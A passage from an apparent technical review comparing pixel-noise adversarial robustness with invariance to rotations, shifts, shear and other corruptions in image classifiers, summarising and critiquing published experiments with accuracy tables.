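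The first condition fails if each image's set contains everything within 30° of it, because the sets then overlap. A picture tilted by 20°, for example, has its own range, which extends to 50°. Yang and colleagues avoid this by defining the sets through the images that occur in the data. Upright houses with a little tilt form one set, which is limited because upside-down houses do not occur. They also assume that each grid of pixels corresponds to exactly one underlying continuous picture. This holds only approximately for real image files, since rotating a file by 10° and back blurs it slightly.

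The ε-balls of pixel noise fail the first condition under any definition. Every image is the centre of its own ball, and neighbouring balls overlap, so only a constant classifier can keep its output unchanged within the ball around every possible image. In practice, robustness is required only around images that occur, but in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, even those balls extend from one class into another. According to Yang and colleagues, this is why earlier proofs that ℓ∞ robustness reduces accuracy do not apply to rotations and shifts.

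Yang's theorem does not contradict the impossibility proved by Tramèr and Boneh, where withstanding shifts involves a trade-off, because their data violate the theorem's second condition. The position of the strong feature in their data is itself informative, so a rearranged example no longer supports the same conclusion about the label. The sign pattern used by Kamath and colleagues violates the condition in the same way. Where moving an object does leave the evidence for its label intact, the theorem removes one possible source of conflict, since the most accurate classifier can also be invariant. The theorem does not establish whether that classifier would withstand pixel noise.

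## Experiments that train for pixel robustness and test rotation and translation

The theorems allow almost any relation between the two properties in a trained network, so the relation has to be measured. The most direct experiment is to train one network normally and another on PGD attacks, then compare them on rotated and shifted test images. If pixel robustness produced spatial invariance, the adversarially trained network would do better. On MNIST, it did about as well as the normally trained network on rotated digits and far worse on shifted ones. On CIFAR-10, the differences were small, and some reversed after adjusting for the adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy.

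### How to search for the worst rotation

Engstrom and colleagues ran this comparison on both datasets. For MNIST, they used a small convolutional network that ends in global average pooling, which averages each filter's response over the whole image and so discards most information about position. For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet, a deeper convolutional network in which shortcuts add each block's input to its output. They followed Mądry and colleagues in training the adversarial versions. They also tested networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but none of those were adversarially trained.

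Rotations again went up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels, with interpolation for the moved pixels and black for the empty edges. Engstrom and colleagues looked for harmful transformations in three ways:

- The grid search tries all 775 combinations of angle and shift.
- The worst-of-ten attack draws ten random combinations and keeps the most harmful.
- The gradient attack treats the angle and the two shifts as adjustable numbers and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range, in the direction that raises the loss.

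| Accuracy left by each attack | Gradient | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |

Ten random guesses cause more errors than 200 gradient steps in every row. The gradient attack also ranks the networks in the wrong order on both datasets, so a study that relied on it could misjudge whether adversarial training helps or hurts robustness to rotation and translation. On MNIST, it makes the adversarially trained network look slightly safer than the ordinary one, although the grid search finds a harmful transformation for nearly every digit. On CIFAR-10, it makes the adversarially trained network look much weaker, although both networks fail on more than 90% of images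 under the grid search and the ordinary one fails slightly more often.

To see why gradients fail, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for a few images. The plots show many low peaks. Gradient steps climb the nearest one and stop, even if a much higher peak lies a few degrees away. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives hardly any direction. Pixel attacks don't have this problem, since PGD tends to end at similar losses wherever it starts. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the small number of adjustable values. An attack with three numbers to adjust has far fewer ways around a low peak than one that can change 784 pixels.

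A classifier can misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one, and misclassify it again at a larger angle still. The grid moves in steps of 2° and 1.5 pixels, so it can miss some failures, and its results are upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy.

Cropping does not explain these failures. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested additional ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 images with a black border wide enough that no rotation or shift pushed any of the image out of the frame. Accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift was 6.55%, compared with 2.80% without the border.

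### The MNIST loss comes from shifts

The same networks, tested on rotations and shifts separately, give a more specific result.

| Test images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarial | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| Random shift | 98.61% | 93.72% | 88.54% | 78.15% |
| Worst shift | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
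| Random rotation | 95.68% | 95.27% | 75.36% | 62.85% |
| Worst rotation | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
| Random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 88.02% | 60.93% | 58.33% |
| Worst rotation and shift | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, adversarial training cut accuracy under the worst transformation from 26.02% to 1.20%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Accuracy under the worst rotation alone rose slightly, from 70.98% to 72.03%, but accuracy under the worst shift alone fell from 89.80% to 34.13%. The additional failures therefore come from shifts, either alone or combined with a rotation.

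The adversarially trained network also made more errors under random transformations. A single random shift caused it to misclassify 6.28% of digits, compared with 1.39% for the ordinary network. For a random rotation, the error rates were 4.73% and 4.32%. The grid search makes the difference for shifts much larger because it tries 25 shifts on each digit and counts a failure if any of them causes an error. An error rate of a few percent per shift can add up to failure on two-thirds of the digits if different digits fail at different shifts.

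The shift row is cleaner evidence of harm than the 1.20% figure, which exaggerates the contrast a little because combining two transformations multiplies the attacker's options. If failures under shifts and rotations were independent, about 64% of digits would survive both searches on the ordinary network and about 25% on the adversarially trained one. Only 26% and 1% survived the combined search, so many digits withstand every shift and every rotation in the grid but not some combination of them.

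The drop under translation is odd because global average pooling should make a digit's position nearly irrelevant, and for the ordinary network it mostly did. Blur from interpolation can't be the main cause, because rotation also blurs the digit and the rotation scores hardly changed. Jacobsen and colleagues' thresholding classifier shows how a network can resist pixel noise without gaining any tolerance of shifts, but it does not explain why a network would lose tolerance. Engstrom and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

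Suitable training can make a network handle these transformations well, but adversarial training on pixel noise does not. Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits gave 95.79% accuracy under the worst transformation, and training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 97.32%. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 58.90% and 69.17%.

### What remains on CIFAR-10 after allowing for clean accuracy

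On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored lower in five of the six spatial tests, but it also scored 12.4 points lower on unaltered images. The lower spatial scores don't by themselves show a general loss of invariance, because a network that misclassifies an upright cat will usually misclassify the tilted cat too. Dividing each spatial accuracy by the accuracy on unaltered images gives a rough measure of how much of its accuracy the network keeps under each transformation.

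| Share of clean accuracy kept on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| Worst shift | 0.714 | 0.736 |
| Random rotation | 0.814 | 0.784 |
| Worst rotation | 0.267 | 0.262 |
| Random rotation and shift | 0.658 | 0.727 |
| Worst rotation and shift | 0.030 | 0.075 |

Most of the apparent loss is gone. The adversarially trained network keeps slightly more of its accuracy under shifts, slightly less under rotations, and more under the two combined.

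In the worst-case rows, the ratio is exactly the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under every transformation tried, because the grid includes the unaltered image. In the random rows it only approximates that share, because a random rotation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, and this happens more often to a network with more wrong answers. The images that the adversarially trained network still classifies correctly are also probably the easier ones. Both effects raise that network's ratio, so its small advantage on shifts may not be real, and its small disadvantage on rotations may be larger than it looks. A fairer test would use only the images that both networks classify correctly. Engstrom and colleagues also give a single figure for each kind of training and don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

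The drop from 75.36% to 62.85% under random rotation matters to anyone who has to use the classifier, whatever caused it, but it is weak evidence that pixel robustness works against invariance. The only large loss of spatial robustness in these experiments is for shifted digits on MNIST.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely orthogonal, meaning mostly unrelated. Their evidence is a combined attack that adds PGD noise to rotated and shifted images. It lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the reductions from the two separate attacks. If noise and rotation exploited the same weakness in the same images, the combined reduction should have been smaller. Orthogonality fits the rotation results on both datasets and the shift results on CIFAR-10, but not the shift results on MNIST, where training against noise did considerable harm.

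One difference between the datasets may explain why the harm appeared only on MNIST. Standard CIFAR-10 training includes random crops, which move the object around in the frame, and standard MNIST training does not. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 66.17% under the worst shift when trained with crops and 46.07% when trained without them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network probably had crops too, and they may have protected it. Testing an adversarially trained network without crops would show whether they did, but Engstrom and colleagues did not include one.

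The other difference is the size of the noise. The usual limit on MNIST, ε = 0.3, is almost ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Larger noise might force a larger change in the features a network relies on. If so, spatial invariance should decline as ε rises.

### Training with larger and larger noise

Kamath and colleagues tested that prediction by training, for each dataset, networks that differed only in ε. On MNIST they used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with ε from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1. They used a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a wider version, WideResNet-34, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, with ε set to 0, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 for both. They measured the rate of invariance under random rotations of up to 180° in either direction, random shifts of up to 80% of the image width, and mixtures of the two.

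The rate of invariance fell as ε rose on all three datasets. On MNIST, for instance, the curve for ε = 0.3 lies below the curve for ε = 0.1 under rotations, shifts and mixtures. Kamath and colleagues report the same pattern for another CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16, and for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. They also found it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an explicit setting for the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

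A steady decline over several values of ε is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, since chance differences between training runs would not usually produce a consistent trend. The curves matter less at very large shifts. A shift of 80% moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 26 pixels out of 32, so most of the object leaves the frame and there is no reason to want the label to stay the same.

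The bigger difficulty is that the score, the rate of invariance, also counts images that the network misclassifies both before and after the transformation. Kamath and colleagues chose this score partly because all the curves then start at 100%, which makes them easier to compare. In their *Supplementary Material* they call it a reasonable proxy for accuracy when clean accuracy is high, but adversarial training lowers clean accuracy to about 80% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100.

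In a made-up example, two networks each keep their label on 81% of the images they classify correctly and on 50% of the images they misclassify, where they are presumably less certain. The first network classifies 93% of unaltered images correctly, so its rate of invariance is 78.8%. The second classifies 80% correctly, so its rate is 74.8%. The second network's rate is four points lower only because it misclassifies more images, and both networks keep their label less often on those.

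The accuracies in the *Supplementary Material* suggest this is a real concern. They cover random rotations of up to 180° in either direction, for networks trained with no rotated images beyond the standard augmentation.

| Network and dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after rotation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.366 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 0.413 |
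| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.44% | 35.35% | 0.374 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.72% | 33.50% | 0.400 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 74.93% | 20.27% | 0.271 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 56.27% | 19.44% | 0.345 |

Clean accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points, but accuracy after rotation fell by less than two. For VGG-16, the 0.9-point difference is about as large as the spread between repeated training runs (0.5 points for the ordinary network and 0.8 for the adversarially trained one). The share of clean accuracy kept after rotation rose in all three comparisons, and TRADES gave similar figures.

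Part of that increase must come from the two effects that make the adversarially trained network look better than it is in Engstrom and colleagues' results. Testing the full range of angles also hides differences between the networks, because both do badly at most angles. Over a narrower range of 30°, Engstrom and colleagues found a slight relative loss under rotation on CIFAR-10. A network could well lose some stability at small angles but none at large ones, where it had little to begin with.

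### Why two versions of the study disagree

The abstract of an earlier version of this work stated that adversarial training left rotation invariance "essentially unchanged". By May 2020, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam were instead reporting a progressive drop in rotation invariance for LeNet on MNIST and ResNet on CIFAR-10 in *Invariance vs. Robustness Trade-Off in Neural Networks* (2020), and the 2021 paper repeats this finding.

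The results most likely differ because they use different scores, and both can be true of the same networks. Accuracy after rotation in the table above could reasonably be called essentially unchanged, but a plot of the rate of invariance for similar networks would show falling curves.

This cannot fully explain the loss of invariance on MNIST. Adversarially trained networks can still classify nearly 99% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, as Engstrom and colleagues' did, so there are too few errors to change the rate of invariance much. A visible fall would have to come mostly from digits that the network classifies correctly when upright. Yet Engstrom and colleagues found almost no change under random rotations of up to 30°. The loss that Kamath and colleagues measured may occur mainly at larger angles, or it may depend on the architecture, since LeNet does not end in global average pooling.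 Their largest ε, 0.4, is also beyond the usual limit.

The later version covers more datasets, more architectures and a second training method, so its finding about the rate of invariance deserves more weight than the earlier abstract. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks recognised rotated objects about as well as before over the full range of angles. The finding therefore supports a narrower claim than "adversarial training makes networks less able to recognise rotated objects".

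### Average and certified accuracy on sheared digits

Researchers have also tested adversarially trained networks on shear, which slants a digit the way italics slant a letter. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) did this in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, where they tried to prove that no harmful transformation exists instead of searching for one.

They first trained a generator, a neural network that takes a digit and a short list of numbers z and produces a sheared version of the digit. Setting z to zero gives a typical shear for that digit, and other values vary it. The allowed set contains every image the generator can produce when the norm of z is at most δ. A verification program then treats the generator and the classifier as one long network and calculates bounds on the classifier's scores over the whole set. If the correct class is guaranteed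 to score highest across the set, the original digit is certified. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program finds an apparent counterexample and checks whether it is genuine. If it isn't, the program tightens the bounds around that point and tries again.

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of training a small network without convolution. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to use features that predict the label equally well in several training environments. The shear augmentation in the last row uses the generator itself to make training images.

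| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on sheared digits | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Shear augmentation | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

The certified figures can exceed the accuracy on sheared digits because they cover easier cases. Wu and colleagues used the first 500 images that each network classified correctly and considered only a small range of shears around the typical shear.

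IRM and adversarial training were less than one point apart on sheared digits and level at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.1, however, the verifier certified 73.8% of images for the adversarially trained network and 37.0% for the IRM network. Compared with ordinary training, IRM was seven points better on sheared digits and 18 points better at δ = 0.05, but 25 points worse at δ = 0.1. Average and worst-case scores can therefore rank two networks differently on a single transformation, even without pixel noise.

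Certified accuracy is a lower bound, however. An image may lack a certificate because it has a counterexample or because the verifier ran out of time. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in robustness, which probably explains much of it, but some of it could arise because the IRM network is harder to analyse. The guarantees also hold only for shears that the generator can produce. Verification researchers have continued to use the test. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes a chapter on the study, and organisers made the shear task a benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

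The table also contains a result opposite to that of the MNIST shift experiment. Adversarial training improved accuracy on sheared digits from 71.6% to 79.5%, and certified accuracy at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 73.8%. Clean accuracy fell slightly, so the improvement cannot come from a better classifier overall. The network has no convolution and so no built-in tolerance of movement, which may have left more room for improvement than in Engstrom and colleagues' network. Training against pixel noise can therefore improve or reduce accuracy under a spatial change. The gain on sheared digits was about a third of the 24.9 points added by shear augmentation.

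## Experiments that train for invariance and test pixel robustness

Researchers have also run the reverse experiment, making networks more invariant to rotations or shifts and then attacking them with pixel noise. In most of these comparisons, the more invariant network was no more robust, and often it was less robust. The best-known example is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the comparison network also fails almost completely under attack. There are exceptions, including equivariant networks that reportedly gained robustness.

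### Training on larger and larger rotations

Kamath and colleagues trained series of networks that differed only in how far the training images were rotated: not at all, by up to 30° in either direction, by up to 60°, and so on up to 180°. They used both ordinary convolutional networks and group-equivariant versions. Parallel series used shifts of up to half the image width. They did not train any of these networks adversarially. They then attacked the networks with PGD on unrotated test images and measured the share of images whose predicted label stayed the same, whether or not it was correct.

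As the training range grew, the rate of invariance rose and robustness fell. The same pattern appeared for shifts and across MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The curves for networks with and without built-in equivariance look much alike, so equivariance gave no visible protection against the loss of robustness.

The researchers also report exact accuracies for ordinary convolutional networks. The first number in each table cell is for training without rotated images, and the second is for training with rotations of up to 180°. The attack uses ε = 8/255.

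| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after random rotation | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.89% → 85.00% | 33.99% → 83.78% | 0.05% → 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.44% → 86.99% | 35.35% → 85.65% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.93% → 58.96% | 20.27% → 59.49% | 0.06% → 0.01% |

The rotation-trained VGG-16 in the table of four combinations shows that a classifier can be accurate under random rotation without any robustness to noise of this size. It cannot show that invariance reduced the network's robustness, because the version trained without rotated images was already only 0.05% accurate under the same noise.

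Any real loss of robustness has to show up at smaller values of ε. Kamath and colleagues report that at ε = 2/255, the CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations of up to 60° kept more than 10% accuracy, while the robustness of the network trained on the full range of rotations dropped by more than 50%. These two figures aren't enough to rank the networks, since a network could lose 50 points and still have 30% accuracy. The ranking comes from the plotted curves. Lower clean accuracy may explain part of the gap between the curves, as it can with the rate of invariance.

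### Are the MNIST figures believable?

Robustness drops much more on MNIST. In their supplement, Kamath and colleagues report that an ordinary convolutional network trained on upright digits had about 65% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.3. When the training digits were rotated by up to 180°, accuracy under the same attack fell to about 20%.

The 65% is surprising because a change of 0.3 is almost a third of the full brightness range, and MNIST networks without adversarial training usually fall to near zero accuracy under a strong PGD attack of that size. An earlier version of the study, *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* (Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam, 2020), reports even higher accuracy, more than 80% at ε = 0.3, for a network trained on rotations of up to 60°. Mądry and colleagues needed adversarial training to reach 89%.

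A weak attack could produce numbers like these. The preprint does not give the number or size of the PGD steps. The 2021 paper uses 40 steps of 0.01, which should be enough to defeat an undefended MNIST network if the pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The attack may have been weaker than ε = 0.3 suggests. Both versions mention normalising the data but don't explain how. This could simply mean scaling pixel values to between 0 and 1, but it often means subtracting the dataset's average pixel value (about 0.13 for MNIST) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.31). Black and white would then be about 3.2 units apart, and an attack with ε = 0.3 would change a pixel by only about 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. An undefended network could plausibly withstand that on most digits.

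The distances to the decision boundary point to the same explanation. The researchers estimated them with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that alters the label. The average on MNIST fell from about 5 for the network trained on upright digits to below 4 for the one trained on the full range of rotations. On the 0-to-1 scale, completely erasing a typical digit is a change of about 9.4, so a distance of 5 would mean that fooling an ordinary network takes more than half the change needed to blank out the image. If the data were divided by the standard deviation, the distance on the 0-to-1 scale is about 1.5, which is far more believable.

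This is an inference from the numbers, and the published descriptions neither confirm it nor rule it out. If it is right, the MNIST results cannot be compared with results at ε = 0.3 elsewhere, but the ranking of the networks still holds because they were all tested with the same attack on the same scale. The CIFAR-10 table probably uses the ordinary scale, because an adversarially trained VGG-16 from the same set of results scored 44.88% at ε = 8/255, close to the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached.

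The two versions of the study also conflict. If upright training gives 65% and robustness falls steadily as the rotations grow, training on rotations of up to 60° should give less than 65%, but the preprint reports more than 80%. The MNIST network has the same design in both versions, so either the training or the attack changed, or the decline isn't steady.

Stronger attacks would have helped settle how much of this is real. Kamath and colleagues tried PGD with up to 100 steps on only two networks, both adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and it lowered accuracy by less than two points. They report no such check for the networks trained only for invariance.

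The direction of the MNIST trend is still probably right, because the 45-point loss is large and the DeepFool distances fell as well. The two attacks are only partly independent evidence, since both follow the network's gradients, and misleading gradients could make a vulnerable network appear robust under both.

The reason robustness fell is less clear. Recognising digits at every angle is harder, and the MNIST network has only 10 or 20 filters per layer, so it may have had too little capacity to keep a wide margin. Another likely cause is that a network trained on all angles has to separate upside-down 6s from 9s, so its decision boundary must pass close to both. The reported distances are averages over all digits, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from such pairs. But the distance to the boundary also shrank on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where rotation rarely turns one class into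 another.

### Shift invariance by design

Singla and colleagues changed the network's design instead of its training images. They had proved that shift invariance shrinks the margin between two images that each contain one dot, and they then tested whether it also reduces robustness on real data.

Experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST compared fully connected networks with convolutional networks that are exactly invariant to circular shifts. The fully connected networks gave the same label after a random shift for only 16% to 21% of images. The attack was PGD with ten steps of ε/5, under both ℓ∞ and Euclidean limits. All the networks had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected ones were more robust to the attack, especially at large ε.

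Those networks differ in more than shift invariance, so the researchers also built a series of MNIST networks that range from one type to the other. Each had 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as the image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Wrapping the image around at its edges gives each filter more positions, and the network averages the responses. The number of adjustable weights is the same throughout the series.

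| Padding in pixels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that keep their label after a random shift | 18.06% | 18.08% | 15.13% | 21.67% | 29.83% | 38.40% | 71.45% | 97.80% |

The more shift-invariant networks were less robust under both kinds of attack. This is the best-controlled evidence that invariance can reduce pixel robustness, because the networks share the same dataset, depth, filter size and number of weights. The first four networks barely differ in invariance, so the comparison depends mostly on the last four. Averaging over more positions may also affect how a network learns, so invariance is the main difference between the networks but perhaps not the only one.

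Singla and colleagues then tested larger networks. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ResNets were more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under strong attacks. Lower clean accuracy therefore can't explain why the ResNets did worse under attack.

On CIFAR-10, the ResNets' predicted label stayed the same for more than 75% of shifted images, compared with 34.79% for AlexNet, an older convolutional design, and 29.18% for a fully connected network. AlexNet and the fully connected network had lower clean accuracy, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least shift-invariant and the most robust of the convolutional networks compared.

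Many other differences between these designs could affect robustness. Singla and colleagues checked one, batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. Earlier researchers had blamed it for adversarial weakness, but VGG networks without it were still more shift-invariant and less robust than AlexNet.

The ImageNet comparison with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, is less convincing. The transformers were much more robust than the ResNets, but the difference in invariance was small. One transformer kept its label on 83.51% of shifted images, while the nearest ResNet did so on 87.23%. A gap of less than four points is a weak explanation for a large difference in robustness, because the two designs differ in many other ways.

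The result is also not universal. On the researchers' artificial sine and cosine waves, the shift-invariant network was the more robust one.

### Rotation-equivariant networks under attack

Built-in equivariance might help where extra training images do not, because the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) tested three such designs in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*. G-CNNs are equivariant to quarter-turns and mirror flips, H-Nets are equivariant to rotations by any angle, and oriented response networks (ORNs) use filters that rotate during convolution.

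The researchers rotated images by up to 10° and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the change, which removes most of the effect of clean accuracy. The table gives the average share of altered versions that fooled each network.

| Dataset and network | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, G-CNN | 0.9% | 1.4% |
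| MNIST, H-Net | 4.8% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, G-CNN | 52.1% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet, ORN | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The G-CNNs did better than the ordinary networks on both transformations. The H-Net did worse, even on rotation, so having inner layers equivariant to every angle did not make its labels stable.

The CIFAR-10 rows look wrong. Almost 89% of random shifts fool the ordinary network here, but Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified only about 11% of images after a random shift of the same size. Dumont and colleagues also found that transformations fooled the ordinary network on fewer than 20% of attempts for every bird image, and they conclude that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds. But a network that labeled almost every transformed image "bird" would also fail on about 90% of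 images overall and on hardly any birds. A mistake in preparing the transformed images could cause that, so the apparent gain on CIFAR-10 deserves little weight.

Pixel attacks fooled the networks completely in almost all cases, and Dumont and colleagues found no significant benefit from equivariance. They used DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. DeepFool keeps changing the image until the label flips, with no fixed limit on the size of the change, so its success rate is close to 100% on almost any network. Comparing how large a change each network required would have been more informative. The experiment therefore does not rule out a gain in pixel robustness.

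Wang and colleagues found that their equivariant networks did gain accuracy under attack, and they attribute this partly to gradient smoothing. In their explanation, a network's gradients are averaged over all the rotated versions of an image. Gradients that disagree partly cancel, so the average is smoother and less useful to an attacker.

This could explain why averaging an ordinary network's outputs over rotated copies makes it harder to attack. It explains less about a network that is already exactly invariant, because its gradients at the rotated copies are the same once rotated back, so averaging them cancels nothing. Wang and colleagues also claim that smoothing helps especially against perturbations at right angles to the symmetry, yet they concede that these networks remain susceptible to those perturbations. The reported gain may well be real, but it could come from something else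 in the design, such as the way the networks share weights.

### Equal invariance, different robustness

A more direct test keeps a network's invariance fixed and changes only the features it uses. Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026) did this in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* with a quantum classifier, which represents an image as the state of a set of quantum bits.

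The classifier samples the image at evenly spaced points on concentric rings. Rotating the image by one spacing moves every value to the next point on its ring, and the design guarantees that the output stays the same. The classifier can still use the average brightness of each ring and the way brightness varies around the rings and between them.

The researchers altered the test images to find out whether the classifier used the average value of each ring or the pattern around it. Shuffling the values within each ring preserves the average but destroys the pattern, while subtracting the average does the reverse. In the table, the MNIST data leave out the 9s, and the CIFAR task has only two classes.

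| Test images | MNIST | Rotated Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Values shuffled within each ring | 35% | 42% | 69% |
| Ring averages removed | 55% | 43% | 72% |

A third alteration visibly scrambled the images but preserved all the rotation-invariant information, and accuracy did not change on any dataset. The classifier therefore had the same invariance on all the datasets, but the features it relied on varied between them. On MNIST it depended more on the pattern around the rings.

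The experiments used transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the noise on a different network and applies it to the target. Classifiers trained on shuffled images, which had to rely on ring averages, were consistently less robust than those trained on images without the averages. Krumtünger and colleagues then blocked the ring averages at the output of a normally trained classifier. This made it more robust to attacks computed on all four kinds of network they tried, with no substantial loss of clean accuracy. Blocking the averages leaves the classifier exactly as rotation-invariant as before, so the gain must come from the features it uses.

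Ring averages are the rotational counterpart of overall brightness, the only feature that Singla and colleagues' shift-invariant linear classifiers can use. An attacker who brightens every pixel on a ring by ε raises the ring's average by ε, which is enough to change the answer if the averages for two classes are close together. This suggests that results on equivariant networks are mixed because invariance removes some features, and the effect on robustness depends on whether the remaining features separate the classes widely.

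The improvement has been shown only against attackers with no access to the classifier. The simplest attacking network, a linear one, relied mainly on ring averages, so blocking them removed the feature its noise targeted. An attacker who could use the modified classifier's gradients might find another weakness. The improvement also held against noise from a convolutional network and a ResNet-18, although their attacks were weaker to begin with.

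### Invariance to shifts does not bring invariance to rotation

Results about shift-invariant networks do not necessarily apply to rotation, because a network can have one kind of invariance without the other. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added global average pooling to VGG-16 to make it less sensitive to position. The original network passes its final feature maps to fully connected layers, which treat each location differently.

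They tested the networks on 160 ImageNet classes, with shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction. They filled the space left by each shift with copies of the image instead of black. The original network lost an average of nine percentage points compared with centred images. A version with pooling at several depths lost five, and a version with pooling only at the end lost six.

Neither version with pooling handled rotation better than the original network. At 20°, the original network still had more than 62% accuracy. The version with pooling at the end scored lower, and the version with pooling at several depths scored lowest, partly because it was also less accurate on upright images. Pooling did not help with changes of size either. It discards where a feature occurred, but the filters that detect the feature still respond to a particular orientation and scale.

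Even the tolerance of shifts was incomplete. In a smaller MNIST experiment, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that accuracy rose and fell in a regular cycle as the digit moved. Earlier pooling layers divide the image into fixed windows. If the windows are two pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes which values are grouped together. A two-pixel shift restores the original grouping, and accuracy recovers.

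Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, found a sharper contrast on MNIST. Before training, they added a wide black border to every digit, enlarging the images from 28 by 28 to 64 by 64 pixels, so that shifts would not push any of the digit out of the frame. Shifts left the accuracy of their convolutional network unchanged, but rotations lowered it more as the angle grew. They also scored how much a change in the images affects what the network responds to. This score stayed near zero for shifts and rose sharply for rotations.

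The opposite pattern also occurred in Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. In Dumont and colleagues' ImageNet test, the ORN did slightly better than an ordinary network on rotations and slightly worse on shifts.

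## Tests with contrast, brightness, colour and texture

Unlike rotations, which move pixel values to new places, changes of contrast, brightness or colour alter the values in place, usually by one rule for the whole image. A change of texture keeps an object's outline but replaces its surface pattern, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. Pixel noise also alters values in place, so adversarial training might help more with these changes than with rotations and shifts. Very small changes of contrast and brightness lie inside the ε-ball, so true pixel robustness covers them. When the changes are larger, adversarially trained networks do much worse than ordinary ones on brightened digits and foggy photographs, but better on images with exaggerated contrast and somewhat better on images with a replaced texture.

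### Brightened and damaged digits

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) introduces a test set of MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, rotation, shifts, brightening, fog, a vertical stripe in which black and white swap, and a version that keeps only the edges of each stroke. Mu and Gilmer chose a severity for each corruption that lowers a network's accuracy but leaves the digit readable, which they checked by eye. Reduced contrast is not among the 15, although they released code for it.

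An ordinary convolutional network averaged 91% accuracy, while five published defences averaged between 78% and 82%. Three of the defences were adversarially trained networks, which made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. The other two were a capsule network, which groups its neurons into small bundles, and ABS, which models what each digit looks like and picks the best match.

These networks differ in design as well as in training. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) instead compared each adversarially trained network with an ordinary one of the same design. The table shows both studies' results for PGD training.

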